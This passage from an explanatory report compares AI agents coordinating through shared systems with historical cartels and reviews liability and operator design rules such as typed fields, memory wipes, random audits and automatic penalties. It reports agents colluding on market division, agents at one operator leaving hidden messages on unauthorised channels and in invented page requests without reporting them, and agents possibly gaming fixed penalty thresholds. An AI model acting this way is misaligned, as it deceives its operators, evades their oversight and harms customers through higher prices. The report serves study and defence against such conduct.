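Agents' logs weaken the prediction, at least for coordination that uses messages. US investigators had to listen to thousands of hours of calls between Nasdaq traders, whereas Wijk and colleagues could take 100 random messages and search the agents' transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity. In a market, however, each firm holds its own agents' logs and may not want to check them. Tacit collusion also leaves no messages, and *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) argues that even reading pricing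 agents' reasoning can't reveal it.

### Rivals' agents and one operator's agents

OpenAI's agents all worked for one company and did not compete with one another, so the incident is poor evidence about cartels. For the same reason, unauthorised cooperation among one operator's agents is probably easier to start than a cartel among competitors' agents, which strengthens the prediction.

The operator also has more power and more reason than a shop to stop this kind of cooperation. It can read every log and shut down every agent, and it is usually the one being deceived. A shop controls only its own agent and may profit from the collusion.

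Wijk and colleagues note that OpenAI has said agents were already using unauthorised message boards during training in May. If the models learned to look for one another during that training, agents trained differently may do so less often.

### Why the analogy may mislead

Most coordination through common systems is useful, so a history of abuses omits most of it. Chan and colleagues compare common systems for agents to traffic lights, which make roads safer in a way that training each driver separately can't. Agents could use such systems to make binding commitments or undo each other's mistakes. The OECD's *Information sharing in competition policy* (2026) warns that loose rules on sharing information may help cartels and that overly strict ones discourage legitimate collaboration.

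Collusion between agents in laboratory experiments also breaks down easily when the agents have different goals or data, as they probably will in real markets. This is a fair objection to forecasts of widespread price fixing, though using different models alone had no reliable effect on collusion.

The choice of cases is a bigger problem. Few cases are well documented, and several of those are well documented because something went wrong. Suppose there are 1,000 shared systems, of which 20 raise prices. If courts and researchers document 15 of those 20 and only 10 of the 980 harmless ones, 60 per cent of the documented systems are harmful, compared with 2 per cent of all systems. The bias could also run the other way, because courts and researchers can't document cartels that stay hidden.

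Fuel databases and credit bureaus are a better guide to the typical effect, because economists could study many of them without waiting for a lawsuit. They found that public fuel data helped stations in some countries and drivers in others, while credit records mostly made lenders compete harder. This evidence suggests that many shared agent systems will do no harm and some will do a lot of harm.

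### Five predictions

The analogy is more useful if it leads to predictions that could turn out wrong:

| Prediction | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Agents that could help one another but have no approved channel will leave messages in fields meant for other uses | Complete logs from several developers contain no such messages, although the agents had shared fields and a reason to ask for help |
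| Competing agents will charge more when only they can see one another's prices than when customers see the same data | In markets assigned at random, prices are no higher when only the sellers see the data |
| A faster price feed will raise prices mainly among agents that respond to price cuts | Prices rise just as much among agents that ignore a forced price cut |
| Coordination will return after an operator wipes the agents' memories, if the reward and a usable channel remain | New agents coordinate no more often than agents with nothing to gain from it |
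| Differences in goals or data will lower prices more than a mix of models from different companies | Mixing models lowers prices by as much or more |

The prediction about stray messages fits what happened at OpenAI, but the prediction came from that incident, so only new cases should count as evidence for it. Refuting it would take a large search. If 3,000 independent trials contain no such message, the true rate is very probably below one in 1,000, but there could still be dozens of cases among tens of thousands of agents.

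The prediction about who sees the data could easily be wrong. Australian petrol margins rose after drivers gained access to the stations' data, although one retailer gave up its access at the same time.

### Who answers for what agents do

The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells firms that "if an AI agent you use does something illegal, you are responsible". The CMA takes a similar position on competition law. A firm may break the law if it could reasonably expect a price recommendation to draw on a competitor's confidential data, even if nobody told it that this would happen. The fine can reach 10 per cent of annual turnover.

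What counts as illegal is harder to say, because the main bans on collusion in the United States and Britain require some kind of agreement or, in Britain, at least a concerted practice. The likely position is this:

| What the agents do | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Competitors' agents exchange messages to fix prices | Probably an illegal agreement | Probably an illegal agreement or concerted practice |
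| Competitors' agents use a supplier that pools confidential data | Possibly illegal, depending on what the firms agreed to | Can be illegal for the firms and the supplier |
| Competitors' agents watch public prices and learn to keep them high | Lawful without an agreement | Not banned without an agreement or concerted practice, but the CMA may impose remedies after a market investigation |
| One firm's agents cooperate against its wishes | Outside the ban on agreements between competitors | Outside the ban on agreements between businesses |

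American courts are still deciding how much evidence of an agreement a plaintiff needs. On 29 July 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, revived a suit by hotel guests against several Atlantic City casino hotels and Cendyn, the software company from the Las Vegas case. The lower court had dismissed it because the guests had not adequately alleged a "rim", according to Foley & Lardner's *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims Against Atlantic City Hotel Casinos* (2026). In an opinion by Judge McKee (2026), the appeals court sent the case back for further proceedings.

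Until then the Ninth Circuit had been the only federal appeals court to rule on such software, and it had sided with the hotels, as Covington's *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Lawsuit* (2026) notes. A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit permits algorithmic pricing case against Atlantic City hotels to proceed* attributes the different results largely to a claim the Las Vegas guests had not made on appeal, that the software pooled confidential data. The new ruling concerns only what the Atlantic City guests alleged, and they still have to prove it.

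The operator of a shared system can be liable too. Cendyn is a defendant alongside the hotels. In Britain, the CMA began investigating Hilton, IHG and Marriott in March 2026 over data they allegedly shared through a pricing tool. TLT's *CMA focus on AI, collusion and competition law* reports that the CMA is also investigating the tool's operator, CoStar. A registry that only lists tools is safer because it doesn't pass secrets between rivals or recommend prices.

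The developer of the underlying model is the hardest party to hold responsible, unless it retrains the model on competitors' private results. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* describes what British regulators call the "many hands problem", in which one company provides the model, another builds the system, a third uses it, and each contributes to the harm.

The OECD has recommended asking whether a firm could reasonably have predicted or prevented what its algorithm did. By this standard, a shop that ignored tests in which its agent followed every price rise would be harder to defend than a developer that never saw the market. *Operational Agency* (2026) also looks for blame in a system's design, and cites the RealPage advisers who allegedly discouraged landlords from departing from RealPage's recommendations.

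### Proposals that don't depend on an agreement

Some proposals rely on legal powers that don't require proof of an agreement between competitors. The FTC can act against unfair methods of competition, but the law that gives it this power exempts airlines. Modi therefore wants the Department of Transportation to use its own similar power against airlines' pricing algorithms, since bills on algorithmic pricing have stalled in Congress. Legislatures can also ban certain software, as New York did with software for setting rents, but a federal court has since blocked part of that law, according to PYMNTS's *Court Ruling Adds Constitutional Wrinkle to Algorithmic Pricing Debate* (2026).

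Jain and Kiran (2025), in *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, propose requiring firms to disclose their pricing agents' prompts and test different wordings before using them. Their evidence is thin. They ran a simulation with two Gemini agents and two products for only ten rounds per prompt. A prompt about efficiency led each agent to specialise in one product after two rounds, while a prompt about beating the competitor led to partial specialisation after five.

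*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* proposes the strictest rule. The law would presume that a firm using a reasoning agent in a market intends to collude, unless the firm shows through tests of the agent's behaviour that it doesn't undermine competition. One objection is that this holds software to a stricter standard than managers, who may lawfully watch a rival's prices and follow them. The paper responds that the law tolerates tacit collusion only because people find it difficult, and agents may not find it difficult.

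Whether that reply works depends on how reliably agents collude, and Tran and Yu's results suggest that many don't. A certificate would also have to specify the agent's instructions, data and rivals, since changing any of these can change its prices. A test that measured only prices could fail an agent that overcharges because it misunderstands its market. It could also pass an agent that would punish price cuts, if that agent had never faced a rival that cut prices.

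## Which design rules limited abuse

Courts and regulators usually step in after a shared system has done harm. Its operator can act earlier, by changing what users can send, see or do. Industries have tried ten main kinds of rule, usually several at once, so economists can rarely measure the effect of just one:

| Function | Rule | Where | Measured effect | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | Every offer must be live | Airline fares | Fares fell during the investigation, then recovered | Airlines raised fares at weekends or withdrew them within hours |
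| Messages | No free or redundant fields | Airline fares | None measured separately | The price itself can serve as a label |
| Monitoring | Rivals see data no sooner than customers | Public fuel databases | Margins fell in Germany and rose in Chile | Rivals can still answer a price cut at once |
| Monitoring | Only old or aggregated data | Meat, rents | None yet | An average of a few firms can reveal each one |
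| Monitoring | Anonymity | Order books on Nasdaq | Anonymous quotes used finer price steps more often | Users of a small market can guess who is who |
| Records, decisions | Limits on purpose | Credit reports, rent software | None measured separately | A program can aim for high rents without the banned data |
| Records | Correction and expiry | US credit reports | 21 per cent of people in one study got a report changed | Small firms have fewer rights than consumers |
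| Access | Neutral ranking | Airline reservation screens | None measured separately | Sellers may be unable to detect bias |
| All five | Operator independent of users | Nasdaq, reservation systems | None measured separately | An independent operator may favour whoever pays |
| All five | Outside monitoring | Nasdaq, rent software | None measured separately | Monitors leave after a few years |

The strongest evidence supports the Order Handling Rules, which put customers' own offers on Nasdaq's screen. Spreads then fell further than changes in dealers' costs could explain. The airline decrees, which mainly banned certain messages, had at best a temporary effect in Miller's study. The likely reason for the difference is that rivals who lose one signal can look for another, while displaying customers' offers adds competitors who have nothing to fear from the dealers.

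Banning offers that nobody can accept may still be worthwhile, because it makes it more expensive for companies to propose prices to each other. Idowu and colleagues describe a European case in which container shipping lines announced future price increases without committing to them. In 2016 the European Commission made the lines stop these announcements but did not fine the companies.

### The former US safe harbour

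The most exact rules concern data exchange. In the 1990s, the US competition agencies set out a "safety zone" for surveys of prices and pay in health care. They would not normally challenge a survey that met these conditions, which WilmerHale's *To Share or Not to Share* (2023) lists:

- A third party managed the survey.
- The data were more than three months old.
- At least five providers contributed to each figure, and none accounted for more than 25 per cent of it.
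- Recipients could not tell which provider had charged or paid a particular price.

A survey outside the zone was not automatically illegal. Other industries adopted the same limits, and in 2014 the FTC issued a statement that applied them generally.

The Justice Department withdrew the policy in February 2023, and the FTC followed in July. McDermott's *DOJ Signals Heightened Scrutiny on Information Exchanges* summarises a speech in which Doha Mekki, a senior department official, explained the department's decision. Mekki argued that a third party can make an exchange more harmful, and that new algorithms have made old data more valuable to competitors. According to JD Supra, Mekki also warned that firms can use algorithms to reverse-engineer their rivals' data.

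RealPage and Agri Stats support the point about third parties, since each was an outside company that allegedly helped its clients raise prices. Even without new algorithms, the fixed three-month age limit had a weakness, because data goes out of date faster in some markets than in others. Petrol prices are out of date after three months, but a four-month-old salary survey still describes current pay if employers review salaries once a year.

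The European Commission's 2023 guidelines base the assessment of data sharing on how sensitive, detailed and recent the data are and how concentrated the market is, instead of on fixed numerical limits. The age at which data become harmless depends on how often firms in the market renegotiate prices. Members of a data pool should in principle see only their own data and the pool's combined figures. Case-by-case assessment fits more markets than a fixed limit, but a small trade association may need a lawyer to apply it.

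US agencies have not yet replaced their safe harbour. They extended the deadline for comments on new guidelines to 21 May 2026. Pillsbury reports that early commenters disagreed about what the guidelines should do, and some asked for safe harbours. The agencies were still working on the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Until they finish, firms must infer the agencies' views largely from settlements such as the one with Agri Stats.

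### What an average gives away

The limits on the number and size of contributors exist because a firm that knows its own figure can subtract it from an average to learn about its rivals' figures. The government's filings in *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026), published in the Federal Register, show how easy this could be. Agri Stats told each meat processor its own price and sales of a product, the industry's total sales and the average price, and some products had only two sellers.

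Suppose one of two sellers has 40 per cent of sales, charges $2.00 a pound and sees an average price of $2.12. If s is its share of sales, x its own price and A the average, its rival's price is

(A − sx)/(1 − s) = (2.12 − 0.4 × 2.00)/0.6 = $2.20.

The seller now knows that it could raise its price by up to 20 cents without becoming the more expensive of the two.

With more contributors, the same calculation gives a seller only the average of the others' prices. How much that reveals depends on the others' sizes. Under the old safe harbour, a seller with 25 per cent of the data might face a rival of equal size, supplying a third of the remaining data. If that rival cut its price by 30 cents, the average of the rest would fall by 10 cents, and the seller couldn't tell which rival had caused it. The average would reveal much more if three sellers had 70, 15 and 15 per cent of the data. A small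 seller that could guess the other small seller's price to within 10 cents could work out the large seller's price to within about 2 cents.

Changes in membership can also reveal individual figures. Suppose five sellers of equal size have an average price of $2.00. One leaves, the others keep their prices the same, and the average rises to $2.05. The seller that left must have charged 5 × 2.00 − 4 × 2.05 = $1.80, and a list of participants shows which seller it was. Agri Stats supplied such lists. Wilson Sonsini's *Agri Stats Settlement Clarifies DOJ Views on Information Sharing* (2026) notes that Agri Stats claimed to make its data anonymous, but the government alleged that recipients could identify who had submitted it.

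An average that hides every individual figure can still support collusion. The firms in Green and Porter's model saw only the market price and punished the whole group whenever it fell. Aggregation prevents targeted retaliation against a firm that cuts its price, but it doesn't prevent a general price war.

### The Agri Stats settlement

The Justice Department and six states filed a proposed settlement with Agri Stats in May 2026, and the court ordered the company to follow it in the meantime. Its limits on data are looser than the old safe harbour's in some ways and stricter in others:

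| Condition | Former safe harbour | Agri Stats settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Processors' private prices | Allowed within the limits | Banned from Agri Stats' own reports |
| Age of data | More than three months | 45 days on average, or 90 days for production decisions |
| Contributors to each figure | At least five | At least three |
| Largest contributor | 25 per cent | 70 per cent |
| Access for buyers | Not required | Required for most reports |

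The limits on contributors apply to reports that cover at least half of US sales in a segment. An Agri Stats subsidiary may keep selling less detailed price reports, which meat buyers can also purchase. It may add a product category only if at least five processors make the product, none of them has more than half of sales, and three buyers have asked for it.

The government insisted on ending the main price reports because of how processors had used them. Its economist, Marc Rysman, found that processors were nearly twice as likely to raise a price the reports marked as low as to cut one they marked as high. After adjusting for other influences, he found that pork prices fell by up to 14.7 per cent and turkey prices by up to 13.6 per cent when Agri Stats suspended its reports on those meats. Bacon prices rose by over 20 per cent when Agri Stats began reporting on bacon and fell by about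 8.6 per cent when it stopped.

These effects are very large for an information exchange, and the bacon result is harder to dismiss as coincidence because prices moved in both directions. But Rysman was the government's expert, and the case settled. Agri Stats also suspended the pork and turkey reports in response to private lawsuits, and those lawsuits may have made processors more cautious about prices even if the reports had continued.

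The age limits may limit abuse less than they appear to. They rule out reports on the previous week, but the data in the monthly reports was already 30 to 60 days old. The 90-day limit on production decisions covers how many chicks processors set aside for breeding. Those chicks start laying eggs at about six months, so even a 90-day-old figure gives at least three months' warning that the industry is expanding.

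The Agri Stats settlement depends a good deal on giving buyers access to the company's reports. The Justice Department called it a "significant red flag" when firms share information with their closest competitors but consider it too sensitive for anyone else. Agri Stats can't charge outside buyers more than the average price paid by processors with a single plant. In the settlement's example, that average is $1,500 a month, so one set of reports could cost up to $18,000 a year, which a supermarket chain can afford more easily than a farmer or a small restaurant.

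### Why the rules fail

Users who lose one signal often find a substitute. Airlines that could no longer signal with ticket dates turned to travel dates, and estate agents can still ask for a commission figure by phone. A regulator can ban using data for a particular purpose instead of banning a specific data field, as the later order against American did, but proving purpose takes an investigation.

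Even a well-enforced rule may not change whether collusion is profitable. In the simple model of delayed detection, with a discount factor of 0.99 per period, two sellers can collude despite a delay of up to 68 periods, and ten sellers despite a delay of up to 10. If a period is a week, a 45-day delay stops neither group, and a three-month delay stops only the ten sellers. Data limits are therefore most useful in markets with a fair number of competitors.

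Supervision is also temporary. The Agri Stats judgment would last ten years, but the government could ask to end it after seven. The monitor would serve for up to seven years, but the government could end that role after three.

Hiding data from rivals can also hide it from customers. If Germany had closed its fuel price database to stop stations from monitoring each other's prices, drivers would probably have lost the one or two cents a litre that the database saved them.

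### Turning the rules into agent infrastructure

Operators of agent systems can copy many of these rules in software, but researchers have tested only a few of the results:

| Rule for agents | What it does | Tested on AI agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Typed fields | Accept only a date, a number or a choice from a list | Partly. An overseer with the power to limit messages to five characters reduced coordination |
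| Write permissions | Let agents use a shared system without leaving messages in it | No |
| Separate memory | Keep agents from reading one another's records | Partly. Wiping memories reliably ended collusion only if the reward had stopped too |
| Logged identity | Record which agent took each action and for whom | No, though logs helped investigators at OpenAI |
| Delayed or aggregated feeds | Show rivals' prices late or only as averages | Partly. Prices fell when one of two sellers could not see the other's prices |
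| Incident reporting | Give agents a place to report harmful conduct | No |
| Automatic penalties | Fine or suspend agents whose conduct looks collusive | Yes, in simulated markets |

Restricting the values a typed field accepts involves a trade-off. Spectrum bidders put codes in the last few digits of their bids, which an operator could prevent by allowing only round prices. But Nasdaq's customers paid wide spreads because dealers avoided the finer price steps, so a rule that removes those steps could also keep spreads wide.

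Write permissions need to cover more than posting, because OpenAI's agents also left messages by requesting pages with invented names. One agent's request should leave no trace that other agents can read.

Chan and colleagues propose several systems that would help enforce such rules, but have not tested them. An agent ID would identify each running copy of an agent and could link helper agents to the agent that created them. Attackers might steal IDs or use them to find valuable targets. A certificate would confirm an agent's properties, such as which tools it can use, but it is only as reliable as the certifier. The company TRUSTe often certified websites' privacy policies without checking them, and a 2009 study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it.

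Chan and colleagues also suggest separate channels for agents, so that an operator could cut off the agents in an emergency while people kept using the service. This works only if most agents use these channels. Rollbacks would undo actions such as a mistaken payment, but users who count on a rollback may watch their agents less closely.

Incident reports from agents could be particularly useful, because an agent may see harm that the other agent's developer can't. The operator would have to filter out false reports, including some that attackers file to distract it. It is also unclear how many agents would report anything. None of OpenAI's agents reported the message board, but in Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test every time it saw an accepted cheat.

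Idowu and colleagues propose that operators log what agents read from and write to memory, and audit agents at random so that they can't learn when someone is watching. Sellers would submit offers without seeing their rivals' current ones, as in a sealed-bid auction. Agents would also change pseudonyms regularly to prevent lasting partnerships. Changing pseudonyms seems to conflict with permanent IDs, but an operator could hide agents' identities from competitors and keep a private record of them. Restricting communication to prevent collusion creates a harder conflict, because it may also leave agents with no way to report collusion.

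One proposal, by Banerjee (2023), would give colluding sellers a reason to cheat on each other. The operator promises to compensate the first agent to cut its price for lost revenue, but only if its rivals retaliate with cuts of their own. This removes the threat of punishment, so each agent has an incentive to cut first. If the scheme works as intended, rivals have no reason to retaliate and the operator never has to pay.

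### A written ban compared with automatic penalties

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents obey a written ban on collusion or need penalties as well. Two AI agents ran competing firms that made the same two products. The firms chose how much to produce, and the price of each product fell as their combined output rose (a Cournot market). The agents couldn't send each other messages, but they saw up to 30 rounds of market history and kept their own notes. They could collude by dividing the market, with each firm concentrating on one product.

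Some pairs of firms had no rules, and others had prompts that banned collusion and market division. A third group faced a program that checked the firms' output against fixed thresholds and applied a published scale of penalties. After a warning, it took 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a firm's profit for the round, with a minimum of $200, and it could suspend repeat offenders. Firms that went back to competing could earn credits to reduce their fines. The program sent both firms their current status each round.

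The experiment used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in three matching and three mixed pairs. Each pair ran 15 times under each set of rules, which makes 90 runs per condition. The score for market division runs from 0 (none) to 4 (severe):

| Result | No rules | Written ban | Automatic penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe division | 71% | 69% | 24% |
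| Runs with severe division | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Firms' average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The penalties lowered the average score for all six pairs. The ban lowered the score from 3.20 to 2.40 when both firms used Grok-4 Fast but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 when both used GPT-5 Mini. But in the pricing experiment by Keppo and colleagues, GPT-5 Mini agents had responded to a similar instruction by charging barely more than cost. Operators therefore can't assume a ban that works in one market will work in another.

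The program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines and suspended firms 12 times. Only 9 of the 90 runs involved no enforcement, so the penalties worked largely by correcting firms repeatedly. In theory, a penalty deters collusion when its size, multiplied by the chance of incurring it, at least equals the gain from colluding.

The scores are less reliable evidence that customers gained, because they measure how firms divide the market rather than what customers pay. The experiment follows a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues, in which a product's price was 100 minus half the total output of that product. Each firm could make one product for 40 and the other for 50. Under ordinary competition, each firm would make about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, so each product would sell for about 63. If each firm made only its cheaper product and produced 60 units, the price would be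 70. But Lin and colleagues' agents often settled on about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other, which gives a price of 57.50. That output scores as severe market division, although customers pay less than under ordinary competition.

The program also penalised firms on much the same measures the researchers used to score them, so a firm could improve its score by spreading its output more evenly, whether or not prices fell. The experiment is good evidence that agents respond more reliably to automatic penalties than to instructions, but weaker evidence that this system protects customers. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds and that markets with more firms still need testing.

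Idowu and colleagues cite a test by Chica and colleagues (2024) on Q-learning programs. In that test, a large enough penalty for charging more than the market average brought collusion close to zero. Such a penalty could also punish a seller that charges more because its product is better.

### What the rules cost

Restrictions on communication can block useful warnings along with collusion. In Vaid's large networks, honest agents' warnings slowed the spread of cheating. Delays do similar damage, since a warning about a security flaw is most useful immediately. Operators can limit this damage by setting different rules for different kinds of information. For instance, the Agri Stats settlement lets processors keep sharing some anonymous data on individual firms' animal feed, but not on their prices.

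Fear of antitrust liability may also discourage AI companies from working together on safety. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked competition experts whether companies that agree to slow the release of new capabilities need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies, such as letters on specific plans. One accepted that some useful cooperation might not happen without an exemption, but still thought existing law was enough. Another pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

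Logging identities reduces privacy. Chan and colleagues suggest that an intermediary could hold people's identities and reveal them only when necessary, but they warn that less anonymity may deter whistleblowers and that security failures could expose personal data. In a market, a complete log also creates a risk of collusion. Whoever keeps it becomes a new hub, because it records every competitor's offers and decisions, the information a cartel would most want.

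The rules also give the operator more power, because an operator that can fine, suspend or delist agents could use the same tools against its competitors. Chan and colleagues give the example of a business that depends on advertising and designs a communication protocol that makes it hard for agents to block advertisements. Idowu and colleagues recommend that outsiders audit the system and that the team responsible for agents' performance not control the thresholds for detecting collusion. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' program published its rules before each run and logged every penalty, which would let a firm check why it was fined.
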